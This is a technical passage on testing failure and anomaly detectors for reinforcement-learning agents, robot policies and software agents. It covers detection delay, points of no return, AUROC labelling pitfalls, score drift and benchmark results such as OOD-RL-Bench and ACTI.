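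Reward monitoring is also slow. An episode of HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 steps, so waiting a few episodes means waiting thousands of steps, and Greenberg and Mannor say that critical failures must be detected in less than one episode. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) compares reward alarms with alarms based on transitions, using 168 disturbances of HalfCheetah agents. The transition alarms use a score that measures how well states and actions predict the next states, and how well the next states predict the actions. Reward alarms caught 44% of the disturbances, with a median delay of 184 windows of data, while transition alarms caught 89%, with a median delay of 42.

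The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The transition monitor, which the researchers' own company is developing, could raise an alarm on any of four quantities, while the reward monitor had only one. Both used a threshold of three standard deviations. If windows were independent and Gaussian, four independent quantities would raise a false alarm within 42 windows in 36% of undisturbed runs, and a single quantity would do so within 184 windows in 39%. Some of both monitors' detections may therefore be due to chance.

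### A wet road that looks dry

A car learned to drive on dry roads, where its brakes slow it at 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, it needs 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 m to stop. It learned to start braking 50 m before an obstacle, which leaves 10 m to spare. Now the road is wet but looks the same to the car's sensors, and the brakes slow it at only 3 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s takes 20²/(2 · 3) = 66.7 m. The car still starts braking 50 m before the obstacle and hits it at √(20² − 2 · 3 · 50) = 10 m/s.

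Suppose the wet stretch begins 200 m before the obstacle.

| Time | Distance to obstacle | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 200 m | The wet road begins |
| 6.67 s | 66.7 m | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 7.50 s | 50 m | The car starts to brake |
| 7.60 s | 48 m | Its speed is 19.7 m/s, where a dry road would give 19.5 m/s |
| 10.83 s | 0 m | Collision at 10 m/s |

The last safe moment is 0.83 seconds before the car first brakes. As with the failed emergency brake, nothing in the car's observations or actions reveals the change until it brakes. A transition detector could catch the change 0.1 seconds after braking begins, which is very fast measured from the first evidence but 0.93 seconds too late.

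The point of no return is the last moment at which an available response can still prevent the failure. An alarm can help only if

detection delay + takeover time < time from onset to the point of no return

where the takeover time is how long a person or backup system needs to take control and act. In the example the right-hand side is 6.67 seconds and the detection delay is at least 7.6 seconds, so even an instant takeover fails.

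If the car can only respond by braking, a better detector can't prevent the collision, but more cautious driving can. The car could always start braking 70 m before an obstacle, which requires a deceleration of 2.9 m/s², achievable on both surfaces. Or it could drive at 17 m/s, a speed from which it can stop within 50 m on the wet road.

The car could also test its brakes early. Braking hard for 0.2 seconds brings the speed down to 19.0 m/s on a dry road and 19.4 m/s on a wet one. If the car then takes 0.5 seconds to respond, it must begin the test at least 76 m before the obstacle. Gentle braking would not reveal the difference, because both surfaces allow a small deceleration. Either approach makes journeys on dry roads slower or less comfortable. A sensor that measures water on the road would avoid this by detecting a wet surface before the car needs to brake.

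The point of no return also depends on what else the car can do. Suppose the next lane is free and the car can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s² on the wet road. Moving 3 m sideways takes 1.4 seconds, so the car can start swerving as late as 28 m from the obstacle. An alarm at 48 m would then leave about one second for the takeover.

### Measuring the point of no return

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied failures of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy had failed on 66 of 481 variations of simulated manipulation tasks. The researchers restarted each failed run from saved simulator states eight steps apart, between 4 and 16 times per state. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from there was at least 50%.

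If the policy carried on, only 14 of the 66 failed runs had any recoverable checkpoint. Adding the option of a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, releases the object if necessary and pulls back, raised this to 34. In the other 32, neither response would have made success likely at any checkpoint, so the timing of an alarm made little difference. Under some other test conditions, the script lowered the chance of recovery.

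A few restarts from a state give only a rough estimate of the chance of success from there. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) used four restarts per state on failed runs of OpenVLA, a related policy. If the true chance of success from a state is 30%, all four restarts fail 24% of the time. Late in an episode, restarts can also fail because the time limit is close, so the study's test of early warnings used only 25 of its 51 failed runs.

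Software agents built on language models show the same gap between a mistake and its first visible sign. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the point of no return in failed attempts to fix bugs by re-running the agents from different steps. In one attempt, the point of no return was step 70 and the first sign of failure appeared at step 76. In another, the point of no return was step 30 and the first sign appeared at step 81, so a monitor that waited for an error message would have been 51 steps late. A third attempt could not be saved after step 25 and never produced an explicit sign of failure.

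*Failure as a Process* (2026) marks similar points by reading the record of a failed run. In its example, the run was beyond recovery after step 7, but the error became visible only at step 14. The paper treats a run as beyond recovery if the agent made no correct recovery afterwards. This is weaker evidence than re-running, because the agent may have been able to recover but didn't.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

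An alarm that comes in time may still do more harm than good. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues considered a monitor that can only stop the robot and restart the task. They calculated that even if it caught every failure at the first step, it would do more harm than good once it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs.

The limit is this low because the robot needs a reset after a failure anyway, so an early alarm saves only the rest of the run. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail, and letting a failing run continue to its time limit takes as long as 0.2 resets. A perfect detector saves the time of 10 · 0.2 = 2 resets. A false alarm wastes the time of about 1.1 resets, because the robot has to be reset and try again when it would have succeeded. The detector saves time overall only if it raises fewer than two false alarms in the 90 successful runs, or about 2%. This assumes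 that failures only waste time. If each failure would also do damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm prevented it, the limit would rise to about 11%.

Real monitors did worse. One counted the steps since the robot last made progress and was tuned to raise a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. With this monitor, each completed task took an average of 0.08 more resets than with no intervention.

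*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a simple rule for a response that can rescue a run or ruin it. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention. Intervening turns a share r of these failures into successes and a share d of the successes into failures. The success rate then changes by pr − (1 − p)d, which is positive only if

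p > d / (r + d)

With r = 30% and d = 10%, intervention helps only an agent that fails more than 25% of the time. Among mostly successful agents, most of the damage came from interventions at the first two steps, when the run was often going well. *PREFAIL* (2026), a study of robots that lift and place objects, found that novelty detectors also tend to flag runs too early.

### Which steps of a failed episode count as positives

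To compute an AUROC over steps, researchers must decide which steps of a failed episode a detector should flag. The braking example has at least three reasonable answers. Suppose a transition detector scores every braking step on the wet road above every normal step, but can't tell the earlier wet steps from normal ones.

| Positives start at | Length of the positive stretch | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
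| The start of the wet road | 10.8 s | 0.65 |
| The point of no return | 4.2 s | 0.90 |
| The first braking | 3.3 s | 1.00 |

The detector and the crash are the same in all three rows, but the score is highest when the positive label starts too late for an alarm to help. If a failure does give early evidence, starting the positive label at the point of no return also counts an alarm that comes in time as a false one.

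The simplest labelling rule counts every step of a failed run as a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that failure began on average 40% of the way through a failed run for the robot policy OpenVLA and 48% for another, π0. Under this rule, a detector that recognised every step after that point and none before it would therefore have an AUROC of only about 0.80 for OpenVLA and 0.76 for π0.

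The rule also harms training. A detector trained with these labels had a balanced accuracy about 19 points lower than one trained to find the failing steps itself. The better detector was trained to give failed runs a higher maximum score than successful runs, and to score the steps after the sharpest rise in a failed run higher than those before it. On average, it placed the start of failure for OpenVLA 42% of the way through the run, close to the annotated 40%.

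Those annotations came from a language model, GPT-5.2, which was asked to find the first irreversible mistake on video. Four human raters agreed with 90.7% of its choices, but they saw each choice before judging it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had marked the videos independently. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* asked four OpenAI models to name the step where an attempt went wrong. On the attempt with the point of no return at step 70, all four chose step 74. On the attempt with the point of no return at step 30, two chose step 17, one chose step 80 and one found no mistake.

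A third rule counts a fixed number of steps before the failure. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, used the 15 steps before the first logged fault, or before the time limit if there was none. They covered part of the camera image, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. A classifier on the policy's internal activations then separated these steps from the others in failed runs with an AUROC of 0.972.

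This rule makes detection too easy when a run fails by running out of time, because the positives are then the last steps of the run. A detector that only counted steps would reach an AUROC of 1 within that run. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that their classifier may be tracking task progress. They also fitted and tested it on the same tasks and starting positions.

With an alarm threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with normal images, the classifier gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some of these may have been correct, since 43 of 100 runs with normal images failed.

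When whole runs are labelled by their outcome, a detector can look accurate even if it raises alarms only near the end. Römer and colleagues found that scores added up over the whole run detected failures largely because failed runs last longer. They therefore credit each detected failure with 1 minus the fraction of the maximum run length that had passed when the alarm was raised, so an alarm at 30% counts 0.7. Their detector, FIPER, scored 0.65 on this measure, while a detector that flags every run at the first step, including the successful ones, scores 0.5. The measure doesn't account for whether the alarm came while the failure could still be prevented.

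*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* compared novelty scores with detectors trained on failures identified by outcome. The table shows balanced accuracy on OpenVLA, averaged over thresholds meant to give false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs.

| Detector | Tasks used for fitting | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Distance to nearest neighbors | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Density-based score (logpZO) | 0.66 | 0.55 |
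| Classifier trained on whole-run labels | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.85 | 0.83 |

On new tasks, every run is novel to the detector, including those the robot completes, so novelty loses most of its value as a warning. Novelty remained useful on a real robot arm doing kitchen tasks, where the density-based score reached 0.90 on the tasks used for fitting and 0.84 on a new one, compared with 0.97 on both for Hide-and-Seek. The trained detectors also need recorded failures, which are harder to collect on a physical robot than in a simulator. The real-robot test had only 58 for the kitchen tasks.

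## Testing detectors on whole episodes

An AUROC depends as much on which steps are used as normal examples as on which steps count as anomalous. On an image benchmark, all normal test images come from one distribution, so a researcher can rank a novel image against any of them.

If we apply this protocol to an agent by switching on a fault at a known step of an episode and ranking the scores after onset against the scores before it, we confound the fault with the phase of the task. The steps after onset come from a later phase, and a detector's score often changes from phase to phase when nothing is wrong. A lander moves smoothly and predictably high above the pad, but at touchdown a leg hits the ground and the lander's velocity changes within a single step, so a detector that measures prediction errors may well score higher late in a normal flight.

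### Score drift

Suppose a detector's score at step t of a normal 500-step episode averages t/500, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3. A fault begins at step 166 and adds a constant amount to the score from then on. The table compares two ways of computing the AUROC. The first ranks the steps after onset against the earlier steps of the same episode, and the second ranks them against the same steps of an episode without the fault.

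| Amount the fault adds to the score | Against earlier steps | Against the same steps of a clean episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The usual comparison gives the detector an AUROC of 0.85 even when the fault has no effect. Starting the fault at a random step doesn't help, because the steps after onset still come later in the episode than the steps before it. Danesh and Fern, and Nasvytis and colleagues, both used random onsets and ranked later steps against earlier ones, so drift may have raised or lowered their AUROCs by an unknown amount.

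### Matched-time comparison

In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues remove this advantage by giving every faulty episode a clean twin. If they edit a fault into a recording, the twin is the recording before the edit. If they apply the fault during the flight, the twin is a second flight with the same random seed and no fault. The detector scores both episodes, and the AUROC compares the faulty episode's scores after onset with the twin's scores from the same time steps. A fault that has no effect then gets an AUROC of 0.5 on average, however strongly the score drifts.

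Matching doesn't remove the extra scatter that drift causes. All the scores after onset go into one pool, so a faulty score from step 200 is also ranked against a clean score from step 450. In the example, ranking each faulty score only against clean scores from its own time step would raise the AUROC in the last row from 0.84 to 0.88.

The matched AUROC can also overstate how well a detector would work in real use, because Mittag and colleagues compute it separately for each pair of episodes and then average. In real use, a detector has one threshold for all episodes and no matched episode for comparison. Suppose the clean scores are around 1 in one episode and around 3 in another, and a fault adds 1 in both. The detector may separate faulty from clean steps very well within each pair, but no single threshold works for both, because the faulty scores in the first episode are lower than the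 clean scores in the second.

One can also measure the drift directly. Mittag and colleagues took clean flights, labelled every step from 166 on as anomalous although nothing had happened, and computed the AUROC. A score without drift would get about 0.5. Their Lyapunov detector, which estimates how quickly a stretch of the flight diverges from the most similar stretch of normal data, got 0.812. With real faults, it got 0.901 when they compared later steps with earlier ones but 0.539 when they compared steps at the same time in the flight, so most of its apparent skill came from telling late steps from early ones.

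Five other detectors got between 0.64 and 0.68 on the clean flights. A kernel density detector, which estimates density by placing a small bump of probability on each recorded state, got 0.376. The score it outputs falls during a normal flight, so the usual comparison makes the detector look worse than it is.

The benchmark also has a simpler correction, which subtracts the clean-flight AUROC from the ordinary one and adds 0.5. For the Lyapunov detector this gives 0.901 − 0.812 + 0.5 = 0.589, close to the matched figure. It lowers the scores of good detectors too much, because an AUROC can't exceed 1. PEDM, the ensemble that predicts the next state, had an ordinary AUROC of 0.935 and a clean-flight AUROC of about 0.68, so its corrected AUROC is about 0.76, compared with a matched AUROC of 0.874. A perfect detector with the same clean-flight AUROC would score only 0.82. Mittag and colleagues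 use the correction as a diagnostic and rank detectors by the matched figure.

### Episode length and task difficulty

When researchers score whole episodes instead of steps, episode length can distort the results just as drift can. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied a robot policy on a simulated benchmark that ends an episode as soon as the task succeeds. Successful runs took a median of 13 planning steps and failed runs took 28, and the number of planning steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000.

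They then tested four real monitors on the same 500 runs, taking the highest score in each run. The AUROCs were between 0.836 and 1.000 because the highest of 28 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 13. When they scored only the first five planning steps, which every run reaches, the AUROCs fell to between 0.444 and 0.629. Only 14 of the 500 runs failed, so these lower figures are imprecise and don't prove that the monitors were useless.

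A fixed early window can't test whether a monitor gives useful warnings later. Li and colleagues borrowed a method from survival analysis to test this. At each planning step t, they compare only the runs that are still going, using scores up to t, so all the runs compared have lasted equally long. They applied the method to a harder version of the task, with an extra mug on the table, where 51 of 500 runs failed. One monitor measured how much the robot's planned actions changed when someone reworded the instruction. It had an AUROC of about 0.6 in each of the first seven planning steps, while the other monitors were at chance. By about step 12, two of the others had overtaken it and reached 0.70 to 0.79. Most of the successful runs had finished by then, so the late figures compare failures with unusually slow successes.

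Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found the same confound. All 262 failures in their experiments were runs that hit the 220-step limit, so counting steps gave an AUROC of 1.000 on every data split. The monitor that counts the steps since the robot last made progress scored 0.979 over whole runs, but only 0.637 when they limited it to an early window.

Differences between tasks can also inflate a detector's AUROC. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) pooled runs of AI agents on many tasks and tested a score based only on each task's difficulty. Its AUROC was 0.945 over the pooled runs and exactly 0.5 within each task. Such a score can help decide which tasks deserve more computing time, but not whether to stop a particular run. The paper also warns against testing a monitor at a fixed fraction of a run, because the run's length isn't known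 until it ends.

### Live faults and edited recordings

A fair test also needs a realistic faulty episode. Recording normal episodes once and editing in the faults saves work, but the edited recording still shows the original flight, even though a fault in an engine or in the dynamics would change where the agent goes next.

If a lander's main engine sticks on while it is falling at 0.50, its velocity rises by 0.02 per step, so it stops falling after 25 steps and then climbs away from the pad. The policy responds to the climb by commanding "do nothing", which has no effect. A detector that uses only the lander's state can catch this fault as soon as the lander reaches heights and speeds that never occur in normal flights.

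Now suppose a researcher simulates the same fault by overwriting the recorded actions with "fire main engine" and leaving the states unchanged. The recorded lander still lands perfectly, and its states are identical to those of the clean flight, so any detector that scores only states must have an AUROC of 0.5. But a transition detector detects a mismatch between the action and the change in state at every step where the engine was really off. The edited recording would wrongly suggest that the per-input detector cannot catch this fault.

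Edits to the states can instead make a fault easier to detect than it would be in a real episode. If the researcher doubles every recorded change in height from the moment the lander is at 0.6, the edited flight ends 0.6 below the ground, which any detector would flag. In a real flight, the policy would fire the engine harder as the lander sped up, and the lander might still land. The policy could even hide the fault completely, as the robot's controller did when it cancelled a constant push.

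This is why Mittag and colleagues applied their engine and dynamics faults live. They argue that editing is faithful for sensor faults, which change only the recorded readings. That is true of the sensor itself, but the agent acts on its sensor readings, so a sensor fault can also change its actions. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes this effect in a device that splits water with an electric current. If the current sensor has an offset that the controller doesn't account for, the controller brings the faulty reading to the target value, and the true current ends up wrong.

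The same would happen to a lander hovering at a height of 1.0 if its altimeter suddenly started reading 0.1 too high. In an edited recording, the reading jumps to 1.1 and stays there. In a live test, it jumps to 1.1, the controller lowers the lander, and the reading returns to 1.0 while the true height settles at 0.9. A per-input detector would have the rest of the episode to catch the fault in the recording, but only a short transient in the live test. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) mentions research on heating and ventilation systems in which the control loop masked the signs of a sensor fault or moved them elsewhere. Other sensor faults may be easier to detect live. For example, noisy readings make a policy fire its engines erratically, so the lander's motion becomes unusual as well.

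### OOD-RL-Bench on LunarLander

OOD-RL-Bench tests eight detectors on nine anomalies, all with one trained LunarLander policy. Each anomaly has 20 faulty episodes of 500 steps, with the anomaly starting at step 166. The table averages over the nine anomalies. If a detector never raised an alarm, Mittag and colleagues recorded a delay of 334 steps, the time from onset to the end of the episode.

| Detector | Matched AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Mean delay, in steps |
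|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Windowed statistics | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement between predictors | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder (reconstruction error) | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM ranked the steps best but was the slowest to raise an alarm because of how its threshold is set. Most of the other detectors use a high percentile of their scores on normal data, while PEDM uses its highest score on any held-out normal transition. One rare event, perhaps a hard touchdown, can set that maximum, and scores during an ordinary fault may then stay below it for hundreds of steps even though they are clearly higher than in a clean flight. AUROC doesn't measure this delay because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

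The averages combine very easy anomalies with very hard ones. The next table gives the best of the eight detectors for each anomaly and that detector's delay.

| Anomaly | Applied | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the readings | In the recording | Windowed statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | In the recording | Windowed statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
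| Readings shuffled in time | In the recording | Windowed statistics | 0.999 | 0 |
| Readings shifted and more variable | In the recording | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Readings delayed by several steps | In the recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Stuck engine command | Live | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Every change of state scaled up | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Scaling that grows over 200 steps | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
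| Scaling only when the main engine fires | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

Per-input detectors do well when readings move outside their normal range. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.981 on the shifted readings, and the kernel density detector did best of all on the stuck engine. Mittag and colleagues caution that the density detector doesn't identify the engine fault itself. It responds to the unusual states that the stuck engine quickly carries the lander into.

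A delayed reading is a real reading from a few steps earlier, so on its own it looks normal. PEDM has an advantage because the recorded action no longer matches the change between readings. A delay during live control might make the lander wobble and so be easier to detect.

The last anomaly in the table changes the dynamics only on steps when the main engine fires, but the benchmark counts every step after onset as anomalous. Suppose the engine fires on 30% of steps. A detector that scores those steps above every clean step, but can't tell the other steps from clean ones, has an AUROC of 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.65. PEDM's 0.636 may therefore be close to the best that a detector of single transitions can do. PEDM raised no alarms in any of the 20 episodes.

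The size of a change affects detection as much as its type does. Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM with the dynamics scaled by five different amounts. When every change of state was 15% larger than normal, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608. When the changes were 2.2 times as large as normal, its AUROC was 0.927, and its false-alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 70% to 17%.

These results come from one task and one policy. The figures in the second table are also a little optimistic, because the best of the eight detectors was picked by its score on the same 20 episodes, and that score partly reflects luck.

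### Six environments and fifteen detectors

Mittag and colleagues followed the benchmark with a larger study of 15 detectors in six environments: LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated walking robots and the small version of Breakout. For each environment they trained ten policies and repeated the whole procedure with each one. Episodes from the same policy resemble one another, so 200 episodes from a single policy are much weaker evidence than 20 episodes from each of ten.

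Their own detector is called ACTI. It scores transitions with two learned models. One model, q_f, predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other, q_r, predicts the current state from the next state and the action. Each score starts from the difference between their log-likelihoods:

i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

The idea comes from statistical physics, where comparing a process with its time-reversed version measures how irreversible it is. Mittag and colleagues hoped that a transition that is simply hard to predict would be hard to predict in both directions, so the difficulty would cancel out.

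ACTI then makes two adjustments. From 20 clean episodes it computes the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of the difference at every time step, and it measures how far the new value is from that step's norm:

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

If normal episodes average 2.0 at step 300 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then values of 3.5 and 0.5 both give z = 3. Finally, the detector averages z over the last 20 steps.

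The table gives the matched AUROC, averaged over ten policies, four anomalies and five strengths.

| Environment | Kernel density | Mahalanobis | PEDM | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.816 | 0.753 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
| Acrobot | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.904 | 0.951 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.769 | 0.890 | 0.969 | 0.986 |
| Ant | 0.652 | 0.916 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| Humanoid | 0.666 | 0.959 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
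| Breakout | 0.693 | 0.797 | 0.805 | 0.909 |
| Mean | 0.715 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.958 |

The Mahalanobis distance nearly matches PEDM on the humanoid and on Breakout but falls far behind on Acrobot. One likely reason is that the humanoid has 45 readings and Acrobot has only six. Three of the four anomalies corrupt the readings, so on the humanoid many small deviations add up to a large distance. DEXTER, which scores statistics of recent windows, averaged 0.905, just below PEDM, but took about 18 milliseconds to score a transition, against 0.2 milliseconds for PEDM and 0.002 for ACTI.

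The detectors differed most on weak anomalies. At the weakest of the five strengths, ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. At the higher strengths, ACTI's lead shrank to 0.01–0.02.

Every detector except a CUSUM version of DEXTER raised an alarm when its score passed the 95th percentile of clean scores. On average, PEDM took 12.5 steps to raise an alarm, ACTI 11.1 and the Mahalanobis distance 53. PEDM's delay of 272 steps in OOD-RL-Bench was therefore largely due to its threshold, though the anomalies also differ. With the 95th-percentile threshold, about 5% of clean steps also raise an alarm. Random alarms on 5% of steps would take 20 steps on average to produce the first one, so a delay of 11 or 12 steps is less impressive than it sounds.

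### What each repair added

The idea that gave ACTI its name did not measurably improve detection. A version with only the forward model had practically the same AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner. To their credit, Mittag and colleagues recommend that simpler version, although comparing ACTI only with other detectors would have seemed to confirm the idea.

Averaging scores over 20 steps helped the most. At the middle strength it raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but delayed alarms by about four steps. Averaging works because a weak fault shifts the scores at many steps in the same direction, while the noise partly cancels. If a fault raises each score by half a standard deviation, a single score has an AUROC of 0.64 and the average of 20 independent scores has one of 0.94. Neighbouring scores are rarely independent, so the real gain is smaller.

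Judging each score against the norm for its own time step, rather than for the whole episode, added 0.009 and made alarms 16 steps faster. This speedup makes sense because a single threshold has to allow for the phase of a normal episode with the highest scores, so it is too high for the other phases. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) use the same method for robots, with a band around the average episode like the one Römer and colleagues tested. The method can work well only if normal episodes follow roughly the same schedule. If one lander touches down at step 180 and another at step 260, the norm for step 200 mixes flying and resting.

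The calibration didn't remove all the drift. Mittag and colleagues repeated the test with made-up onset labels on clean episodes, and 8 of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI itself, separated the steps labeled anomalous from the others.

Including the action added 0.010 in the main study. In a pilot that used a single policy and ranked later steps against earlier ones, the same change had seemed to add 0.09. The main study changed both the comparison and the number of policies, so it isn't clear how much of the difference was due to drift. Relying on the pilot would have overstated the value of the action about ninefold.

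ACTI's lead of 0.041 over PEDM is about as large as the gain from averaging, and PEDM had neither averaging nor calibration. Adding both to PEDM might close much of the gap. The comparison between per-input and transition detectors is more reliable. One variant in the study applied the Mahalanobis distance to the state and action together, with the same calibration and averaging as ACTI, and reached 0.862, which is 0.096 below ACTI. The gap was a similar 0.090 between the plain Mahalanobis distance and PEDM, neither of which had calibration or averaging.

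### Anomalies missing from the average

These averages cover four anomalies: noisy readings, readings that drop to zero, shifted readings and a stuck actuator. Only the stuck actuator was introduced while the agent was running. The other three corrupt recorded readings, and on LunarLander such faults had been among the easiest in the benchmark to detect.

Before running any detector, Mittag and colleagues screened all nine anomalies in each of the six environments. An anomaly passed only if its measured effect grew steadily with its strength and came in at least five distinct sizes, and if the anomaly didn't make the simulator unstable. Changes tied to an action also had to affect between 20% and 80% of normal steps. The screening was meant to stop anyone from choosing strengths that favored a particular detector. Of the 54 combinations of anomaly and environment, 39 passed, but only four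 anomalies passed in all six environments. Delayed readings and changes tied to an action each failed in four. Mittag and colleagues had planned to require six shared anomalies, but they lowered the number to four after the screening, before they had any detector results.

Combinations that passed in only some environments are reported separately. Ten of these involve changes in dynamics or delayed readings. The last column of the table is for a version of ACTI without the action.

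| Environment and change | Mahalanobis | PEDM | ACTI without the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, scaled dynamics | 0.545 | 0.790 | 0.803 |
| LunarLander, gradual scaling | 0.533 | 0.729 | 0.720 |
| LunarLander, delayed readings | 0.504 | 0.733 | 0.517 |
| Acrobot, scaled dynamics | 0.537 | 0.948 | 0.936 |
| Acrobot, gradual scaling | 0.522 | 0.894 | 0.879 |
| Acrobot, change tied to one action | 0.501 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
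| Breakout, scaled dynamics | 0.835 | 0.727 | 0.890 |
| Breakout, gradual scaling | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.809 |
| Breakout, delayed readings | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.662 |
| Breakout, change tied to one action | 0.419 | 0.600 | 0.897 |

On these ten, the Mahalanobis distance averages 0.565 and PEDM 0.725. The gap of 0.160 is nearly twice as large as on the four shared anomalies, so the headline averages understate how far a per-input detector falls behind PEDM when the dynamics change. The Mahalanobis distance did beat PEDM on scaled dynamics in Breakout, where the changed game probably produced unusual images.

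Knowing the action added little partly because of how the tests were set up. The policies nearly always chose the same action in the same state, with 5% random actions in the environments that have a fixed list of actions. Suppose a lander at a velocity of −0.50 fires its main engine 96% of the time and reaches −0.48. If the engine fails, the next velocity is −0.53. A model that isn't given the action already rates this transition as unusual, because −0.53 normally follows only the 4% of the time when the policy chooses another action. If the policy instead fired the engine half the time, −0.53 would be ordinary, and the model could detect the fault only if it was told that the engine was supposed to fire. Mittag and colleagues expect the action to matter more for policies with more varied actions, but they haven't tested this.

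The delayed readings on LunarLander suggest how large the effect can be. Each delayed reading follows from the one before it as in a normal flight, and the only abnormality is that the recorded actions don't match the readings in time. ACTI scored 0.517 there without the action, hardly better than chance, and about 0.68 with it.
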